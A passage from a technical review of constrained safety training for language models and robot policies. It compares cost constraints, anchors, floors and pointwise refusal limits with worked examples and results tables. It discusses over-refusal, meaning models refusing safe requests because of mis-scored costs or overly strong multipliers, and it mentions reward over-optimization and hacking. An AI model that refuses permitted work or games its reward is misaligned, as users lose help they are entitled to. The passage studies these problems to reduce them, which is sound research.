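| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| Preference training on reward alone | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| C-DPO, multiplier 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, multiplier 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Beaver-v1 went far below the limit and had the lowest reward, which looks like unnecessary caution. C-DPO with a multiplier of 0.4 stayed just within the limit and earned much more reward.

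But that policy probably relies heavily on safety compensation. The paper reports an average cost of −0.58 with a spread of 16.70. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 49% of the responses would have costs above zero if that spread is a standard deviation, or about 44% if it is a variance. The higher reward may therefore come partly from answering harmful requests, and Beaver-v1's lower average may reflect some necessary caution.

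SACPO trains in two stages, first for helpfulness and then for safety. In theory, the first stage multiplies the reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and the second multiplies the result by $\exp(-\lambda c/\beta)$. Together they give the same solution as training once on $r-\lambda c$, so splitting the training doesn't protect safe answers from cost differences.

The settings Peng and colleagues list for SACPO amount to a multiplier of 4. A fixed weight can transfer poorly between models. In their results, the average cost was −8.32 for Alpaca-7B but 4.12 for Llama 3.2 3B, and nearly half of the Llama model's responses still scored as harmful.

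Preference data can also encode the idea behind rectified cost. A developer can label every safe response as better than every harmful one and rank safe responses against each other by helpfulness alone. Small cost differences between safe answers then have no effect, but a safe answer wrongly labeled harmful still ranks below a refusal.

### The forms side by side

The last column gives the shares of harmful answers, helpful answers and refusals in the mis-scored example. With correct scores, the shares would be 5%, 83% and 12%.

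| Form of constraint | Push on responses that score as safe | Mis-scored example |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost (Safe RLHF, C-DPO) | Full multiplier | 0.1 / 12 / 88 |
| Fixed penalty on the average (CS-RLHF) | Full penalty until the average meets the limit | 0.1 / 12 / 88 |
| Average plus a margin (HC-RLHF) | Full multiplier near the mean, less for safer responses | 0 / 2 / 98 |
| Rectified cost (RePO) | None | 5 / 83 / 12 |
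| Distributional dominance | Depends on the trusted model | 5 / 83 / 12 |

The first three rows use a limit of −0.9, and the rectified form uses 0.05. The last row assumes the trusted model described above.

For a developer who wants to preserve competence, rectified cost with a small positive limit is the best default. Rectifying removes cost differences among answers that score as safe, and the positive limit allows the multiplier to fall. The developer should first sample helpful answers to safe prompts and count how many score above zero, since rectifying won't protect those. If many do, the developer should correct the cost model before choosing a constraint. HC-RLHF's held-out test is useful with any of these forms because it adds no pressure during training, but it should measure the share of harmful responses as well as the average cost.

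### Limiting the penalty to unsafe states

For robots, safety compensation can also happen within a single attempt, when many safe steps offset a few dangerous ones. *SafeDojo* counters this by averaging risk over only the 16 riskiest steps. If a robot has a 90% chance of contact on 16 of 200 steps and no risk on the others, the ordinary average is 7.2%, which is below a limit of 20%, but the average over the 16 riskiest steps is 90%.

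SafeVLA, the constrained method for pretrained robot policies, uses PPO and a multiplier to penalize cost in every state. ShieldVLA, by Tayal and Nambi, instead trains on either task reward or safety, depending on the state.

The decision comes from a safety critic. Let $\ell(o)$ be a safety margin for the current camera image, positive if the situation is safe and negative if it isn't. The critic learns

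$$Q_s(o,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(o)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(o),\;\mathbb{E}_{o'}\big[\max_{a'}Q_s(o',a')\big]\Big\}.$$

The minimum makes the critic track the worst moment ahead instead of a sum of costs. Suppose a robot has a margin of 0.5 now, but its next state has a value of −0.2 because a collision has become unavoidable. With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic's value is about −0.19, so it flags the action before the collision happens.

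If the critic's safety value is above a threshold $\delta$, training uses the ordinary reward gradient with no safety penalty. Otherwise, training drops the reward and moves the action toward a higher safety value. A multiplier controls the strength of this recovery gradient and has no effect when the value is above $\delta$. The critic operates only during training, so the finished robot runs the policy alone.

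Tayal and Nambi get the margins from a vision-language model that scores each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. They calibrate the scores with one safe-or-unsafe label per attempt. The table shows success rate and average cost in simulation:

| Task | Unconstrained | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car avoiding obstacles | 0.08 / 45.7 | 0.22 / 2.66 | 0.32 / 1.3 |
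| TurtleBot navigation | 0.30 / 22.2 | 0.34 / 14.6 | 0.54 / 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 0.45 / 13.2 | 0.59 / 1.82 | 0.68 / 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 0.15 / 14.1 | 0.34 / 8.98 | 0.49 / 5.50 |
| Robot arm reaching | 0.10 / 45.0 | 0.34 / 13.4 | 0.45 / 3.50 |

ShieldVLA beat SafeVLA on both measures in every task. It reduced cost by an average of about 47% across the five tasks, not the 57% stated in the paper's summary. The text also describes its cost in the car task as zero, but the table lists 1.3.

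The success rates don't measure competence alone, because an attempt succeeds only if the robot reaches its goal without a single violation. The unconstrained car's success rate of 0.08 could mean that it rarely reached the goal, or that it usually entered an unsafe area on the way. For the same reason, SafeVLA's higher success rates don't show that it preserved the pretrained model's skills. An appendix, however, defines success in the car task as reaching the goal, which makes that row even harder to interpret.

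*SafeDojo* measures task success both with and without the collision-free requirement. Its constrained method had the best average task success on its simulated benchmark, ahead of baselines that included SafeVLA and methods trained on reward alone. A policy can therefore perform well under a constraint on predicted cost, although SafeDojo also trained in a learned video simulator, which may account for much of the gain.

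Tayal and Nambi tested the gate separately on TurtleBot navigation, keeping the same type of critic and the same margins:

| Use of the safety critic | Success rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with a multiplier | 0.33 | 7.80 |
| Gate | 0.54 | 6.90 |

They attribute the improvement to the gate, but the comparison doesn't support their full explanation. The penalty in this test, $\lambda\max\{0,-Q_s\}$, is already zero wherever the critic's value is positive, so both versions left clearly safe states alone. The main differences were that the gate dropped the reward gradient in flagged states and could flag states slightly inside the safe region. The gate probably raised the success rate by preventing the reward and recovery objectives from pulling the policy in opposite directions.

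The gate can also make the policy too cautious if the critic is poor. When Tayal and Nambi replaced the detailed margins with a simple collision signal, success fell from 0.54 to 0.31 on TurtleBot navigation and from 0.45 to 0.25 with the robot arm, and cost also fell. They explain that the gate fired too early and kept the policy out of safe states. In household fetching, however, success rose from 0.49 to 0.60 and cost rose from 5.50 to 7.14.

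The threshold $\delta$ also affects both cost and success. In a separate test with the car, raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 cut cost from 0.82 to 0.08 but lowered success from 0.46 to 0.41. At the default of 0.20, success was 0.37. A developer should therefore try several thresholds.

Tayal and Nambi also dimmed or warmed the lighting without retraining the policies. Each cell gives success rate and average cost:

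| Task | SafeVLA, normal light | SafeVLA, changed light | ShieldVLA, normal light | ShieldVLA, changed light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot navigation | 0.34 / 14.6 | 0.30 / 22.7 | 0.54 / 6.9 | 0.59 / 5.7 |
| Household navigation | 0.59 / 1.82 | 0.59 / 2.33 | 0.68 / 1.44 | 0.64 / 0.91 |
| Household fetching | 0.34 / 8.98 | 0.32 / 8.33 | 0.49 / 5.50 | 0.45 / 6.33 |

Success changed by at most 0.05 for either method. ShieldVLA's cost fell and SafeVLA's rose in both navigation tasks, but the pattern reversed in the fetching task. The gate doesn't operate after training, so any extra robustness must be in the policy's weights, perhaps because the policy learned to stay farther from hazards. These results therefore don't fit Tayal and Nambi's suggestion that unfamiliar images lower the critic's estimates, so the gate fires earlier and steers the robot toward recovery.

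## Holding on to competence with anchors and floors

No harm constraint requires a model to keep any of its abilities. Developers can add that requirement with an anchor or a floor. An *anchor* penalizes any change from the starting model, good or bad. A *floor* sets a minimum for a specific ability, such as accuracy in algebra, and leaves the model free to change in other ways.

### The KL weight as an anchor

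The KL penalty is the most common anchor, and its weight $\beta$ sets how strongly it penalizes drift. The table shows the exact solution to the three-response example at three weights, as percentages of harmful answers, helpful answers and refusals.

| KL weight | Result with the multiplier fixed at 1.85 | Multiplier that meets the threshold | Result at that multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 / 94 / 6 | 1.0 | 5 / 89 / 6 |
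| 1 | 5 / 83 / 12 | 1.85 | 5 / 83 / 12 |
| 5 | 44 / 44 / 12 | 8.6 | 5 / 74 / 21 |

With a fixed multiplier, a strong anchor blocks the change that safety training is meant to produce. The starting model gave the harmful answer 60% of the time, and the KL penalty penalizes unlearning that behavior just as it penalizes forgetting algebra.

An adaptive multiplier rises almost in proportion to the KL weight, which overrides the anchor. The anchor then mainly affects the split of the remaining probability between the two safe responses, a helpful answer and a refusal. At a KL weight of 5, the helpful answer is only 3.5 times as likely as the refusal, close to the reference policy's ratio of 3, so the model has lost most of the improvement the reward would have brought.

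A stronger anchor also does little to offset errors in the cost model when the threshold stays the same. The ratio of the multiplier to the KL weight, which magnifies such errors, falls only from 2.0 to 1.7 across the table. In the version where the cost model scores the helpful answer −0.2, helpful answers can't exceed 12.5% at any KL weight. A developer who sees refusals from this cause should correct the scores or loosen the threshold, because raising the KL weight won't remove them.

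A larger KL weight limits how far errors in the reward model can move the policy. But Dai and colleagues, in their work on keeping responses within the reward model's training data, argue that the right weight is hard to find because distance from the starting model is a poor guide to where the scores are reliable. The penalty can discourage a distant response that the reward model scores correctly and allow a nearby one that it scores wrongly. They compared several KL weights to study reward over-optimization, without a harm constraint.

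### Replay, weight averaging and low-rank updates

Other anchors act on the training data or the weights. *Replay* mixes examples from older tasks into the new training. InstructGPT replayed pretraining text during reinforcement learning, and Safe RLHF replayed Alpaca's instruction data. *Weight averaging* blends the trained weights with the starting weights. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix and trains a small correction, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million.

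Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, compared all three on two instruction-tuned models. They trained each model on 10,000 safety examples from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, first with supervised learning and then with direct preference optimization. The replay runs added 10,000 general examples. The table averages four safety tests and six tests of other qualities, including knowledge, instruction following and robustness to altered inputs:

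| Method | Qwen 7B: safety | Qwen 7B: general | Llama 8B: safety | Llama 8B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.8 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| Plain safety training | 88.4 | 51.8 | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| With weight averaging | 77.6 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 48.2 |
| With LoRA | 89.2 | 42.9 | 80.1 | 32.8 |
| With replay | 73.7 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 48.0 |
| With gradient projection | 87.8 | 55.0 | 80.0 | 47.9 |

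Weight averaging and replay recovered much of the lost ability, but they reduced the safety gain by between a third and three-fifths. A shorter or weaker run of plain safety training might have reached a similar compromise, but the study included no such run at matched safety.

LoRA did worst on general ability. The Llama model's instruction-following score fell from 67% to 17%, compared with 43% after plain training. Yet *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that supervised LoRA training on direct refusals made reasoning models as safe as full training did and kept their reasoning close to its original level. In Huang and colleagues' *Safety Tax* experiments, full training on similar data had cut a model's reasoning score by about half.

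The two LoRA studies tested different abilities, and only Sun and colleagues' models went through a second stage of preference training. The learning rate could matter too. A low rank limits the directions in which a matrix can change but not the size of the change, so a large enough update can still ruin a skill. Developers should test how using LoRA affects a model's abilities, including instruction following.

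Some favorable evidence for anchors comes from the reverse problem, keeping a safe model safe while it learns something harmless. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions while keeping a running average of its weights:

$$\bar\theta_t=\eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\eta)\,\theta_t.$$

The model complied with 2.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 16% after ordinary fine-tuning, and answered harmless prompts about as well. The average more likely helped by smoothing the updates than by retaining knowledge from the original weights, the explanation Kim and colleagues give. In their formula, the original weights' share after $t$ steps is only $\eta^t$, which is less than one in a million after ten steps at their setting of 0.25. The experiment tested whether the model kept its safety, not whether safety training preserved its other abilities.

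LoRA has had mixed results on this reverse problem. It reduced the loss of safety in Kim and colleagues' tests, but *SaLoRA* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning weakened safety even on harmless data.

### Protecting chosen directions

The best compromise in Sun and colleagues' comparison came from *gradient projection*, which protects selected abilities instead of every weight. The method computes a gradient for each of a few general tasks, the direction in which that task's loss changes fastest. It then removes from each safety update the part that lies along those directions:

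$$\tilde g=g-U\,U^{\top}g.$$

Here $g$ is the safety gradient and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the task gradients. If the safety gradient is $(3,4)$ and the only protected direction is $(1,0)$, the model trains on $(0,4)$. A small enough step leaves the protected task's loss unchanged. Larger steps can still raise that loss, and the projection also blocks changes that would have improved performance on the protected task.

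Protecting a direction mainly preserved abilities related to the data it was computed from. Preference training without protection lowered the Qwen model's score on SimpleQA, a hard test of factual knowledge, from 3.3% to 1.6%. Protecting a direction computed from helpfulness data raised the final score only to 1.9%, while protecting one computed from truthfulness data raised it to 3.2%. The directions also go out of date. When Sun and colleagues computed them only once, the score was 1.5%, no better than with no protection.

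In the supervised runs, projection took about 2 hours 56 minutes, replay took 4 hours 5 minutes, and plain training took 1 hour 49 minutes. None of these runs used an adaptive multiplier, which could amplify any part of the safety gradient that projection leaves in place.

### Leaving the weights frozen

The strictest anchor is to leave the weights unchanged. LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, computes a multiplier from sampled responses, much as one-shot dualization does, but never trains the policy. In its simplest version, the frozen model generates several responses to each request and the system returns the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$. The average cost falls as the multiplier rises, so a binary search can find the smallest multiplier that meets the threshold.

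For a Llama model with three billion parameters, this multiplier was 0.6. Raising it to 2 made the selected responses less helpful and only slightly less harmful, according to the learned scorers. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed with the multiplier. However, it tended to rate helpful answers as harmless too, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

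Safe RLHF still had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness under both kinds of evaluation. Selection can only return something the frozen model already writes. Versions of LARA that steer each token don't need to generate several full responses, but the learned scorers rated their answers less helpful than the starting model's.

The paper also bounds the error in the estimated multiplier, but the bound is useless at small KL weights. With scores between −1 and 1, multipliers up to 1 and a KL weight of 0.1, the bound contains a factor of $e^{80}$. A developer should instead check the multiplier by measuring cost on new prompts.

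Freezing the weights prevents forgetting, but the system can still suppress good answers. In the three-response example, the helpful answer is wrongly scored at −0.2. If the model writes 16 responses to each request and the multiplier is 0.9, the helpful answer has a combined score of 0.98 and the refusal 0.90, so the user gets a helpful answer 99.7% of the time. At a multiplier of 1.1, the scores are 1.02 and 1.10, and the user gets a refusal 81% of the time. Lowering the multiplier restores the old behavior immediately, which is an advantage over retraining.

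### Stopping where a reward model stops being useful

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) combined an anchor with minimum scores. Its experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations, so the numbers are now of historical interest.

One scorer measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and another measured whether the two had the same intent. When the researchers trained on either score alone, a separate measure of quality rose and then fell. They called the score at which quality peaked the *proxy point*. Because the two scores were correlated, the best pair of proxy points differed from the pair found by training on each score alone.

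The team then reversed the usual roles of reward and KL divergence. Training minimized divergence from the pretrained model, subject to each score reaching its proxy point:

$$\min_\pi\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i]\ge\theta_i\ \text{ for each scorer } i.$$

Once a score reaches its target $\theta_i$, training no longer pushes it higher, and the anchor pulls the policy back toward its starting point. Another version required each score to equal its target. Its multipliers could become negative, which pushed a score back down if it exceeded the target.

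Both versions achieved better quality than PPO with hand-tuned fixed weights, and the equality version was also more stable than PPO when training ran three times as long. Lowering the targets by 10% sped up early progress but reduced final quality, while raising them by 10% led to over-optimization.

Finding a proxy point requires a trusted measure of quality. Moskovitz and colleagues used other automatic text measures instead of human judges, so the improvement may not match what people would prefer. Dai and colleagues later tested this method and found that a steady score does not guarantee steady quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes newer defenses, including signals for stopping a run early and corrections for distribution shift.

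### A minimum for helpfulness

A developer can also reverse the Safe RLHF problem and maximize safety while requiring a minimum level of helpfulness. The adaptive multiplier then rises when helpfulness falls below that minimum. If the multiplier overshoots, the immediate risk is to safety rather than competence.

The reversal can help when the cost model is wrong. Suppose the cost model again scores the helpful answer −0.2 instead of −1, and training minimizes this cost with a KL weight of 0.1 and a floor of 0.7 on the average reward. The exact solution gives about 87.5% helpful answers, 12.5% refusals and almost no harmful answers. With the same error, the average harm constraint led to 88% refusals.

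But the harmful answer has the highest reward in this example, so a floor of 0.85 would force the model to give it at least a quarter of the time. A developer needs to check that safe answers alone can reach the floor.

In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) tested a helpfulness floor on PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained linear scorers for safety and helpfulness on numerical representations of the text. They set the floor 70% of the way from the reference policy's helpfulness to the highest available, so meeting it required a large improvement rather than just preventing a loss.

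| Learned score | Reference policy, training data | New policy, training data | New policy, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −1.900 | −1.603 | −1.604 |
| Helpfulness (floor: −0.647) | −0.887 | −0.648 | −0.629 |

Helpfulness came within a thousandth of a point of the floor on the training data and exceeded it on the test data. Safety also improved, so the two learned scores can rise together. This is weak evidence about competence, because the policy only chose between two existing responses to each prompt, and the same scorers guided the choice and judged the result. No language model was fine-tuned, so no pretrained behavior could be lost.

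Latham and Moharrami's helpfulness scorer learned only from comparisons, so a floor of −0.647 means nothing outside this scorer. A developer can avoid the problem by setting the floor relative to the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]\;\ge\;\Delta.$$

Setting $\Delta=0$ requires the new model to be at least as helpful as the old one on average. To allow for errors in the scorer, the paper offers a cautious version that raises the floor by a bound on the error. If this version can't certify that any policy meets the higher floor, it reports that instead of returning a model.

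### A limit for every example

An average floor has the same weakness as an average harm limit. Better answers about cooking can make up for refusals to discuss chemistry. *Every Sample Counts* addresses this with *pointwise constraints*, which apply to each training example separately. Its safety experiment minimized KL divergence from a helpful model on ordinary instructions, subject to

$$\pi(\text{refusal}\mid x)\ge p_u\ \text{ for every unsafe prompt},\qquad \pi(\text{refusal}\mid x)\le p_s\ \text{ for every safe prompt}.$$

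The second condition directly guards against over-refusal. Each example has its own multiplier, so a harmful prompt whose constraint is hard to satisfy doesn't increase the weight on a tax question.

Some examples may be impossible to satisfy, perhaps because of a wrong label, and their multipliers would then grow without limit. The relaxed version gives each example some slack $u$ and adds a penalty of $b\,u^2$ to the objective. At the best solution, the multiplier equals $2bu$, so if $b$ is 10 and an example needs a slack of 0.3, its multiplier settles at 6.

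The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with seven billion parameters. The table gives its divergence from the helpful model on new ordinary instructions, and the share of responses to safety test prompts that the Safe RLHF team's cost model scored as harmless:

| Training | KL divergence | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 1.9 | 71% |
| Average constraint, limit −0.32 | 0.37 | 53% |
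| Average constraint, limit −0.24 | 5 | 78% |
| Pointwise constraints | 0.2 | 96% |
| Pointwise with slack, $b=20$ | 0.12 | 77% |
| Pointwise with slack, $b=10$ | 0.087 | 60% |

Pointwise constraints made the model safer with less drift than either average constraint. In a separate test, the pointwise model refused every unsafe prompt, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows ordinary instructions, fell by 5%. With the average constraint and the other baselines, the win rate fell by 9% at the same refusal rate. Slack reduced drift further but made the model much less safe, so it is best reserved for examples that can't meet the limit.

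This was supervised training on a fixed set of prompts, and a multiplier attached to one example has no direct effect on a new prompt. The results are promising for reducing over-refusal, but AlpacaEval doesn't test it thoroughly because it contains few safe requests that look dangerous.

### Gaps and conflicts between floors

A floor protects only the abilities it measures. Girgis and colleagues used correct answers to school mathematics questions as a constraint, but a model could satisfy it while forgetting French. A model may also learn the specific questions used to measure a floor and get worse at similar ones, so developers need separate questions for the final evaluation.

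Adding more floors closes some gaps but can make the problem infeasible, even if the model could meet each floor separately. In the three-response example with correct scores, one policy can earn an average reward of 0.85 and another can keep harmful answers to 5%, but no policy can do both, because the highest possible average reward at that rate of harm is 0.81. If training imposed both constraints, their multipliers would keep rising.

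Even a feasible set of floors can require large multipliers. Latham and Moharrami bound the multipliers using any policy that clears every floor. If that policy's objective is one point below the best value achievable without floors, and it clears each floor by 0.1, the optimal multipliers add up to at most 10. If it clears each floor by only 0.01, the bound rises to 100.

Measurement noise also causes false alarms. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on a new sample of 400 questions has a standard error of two percentage points. Suppose a developer sets ten independent floors, each one standard error below the model's true score. Even if the model has lost nothing, at least one floor will appear broken in about 82% of evaluations. Setting the floors two standard errors below cuts this to 21%. A developer should therefore use a few floors for broad abilities, set them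 low enough to allow for noise, and track the remaining abilities without making them constraints.
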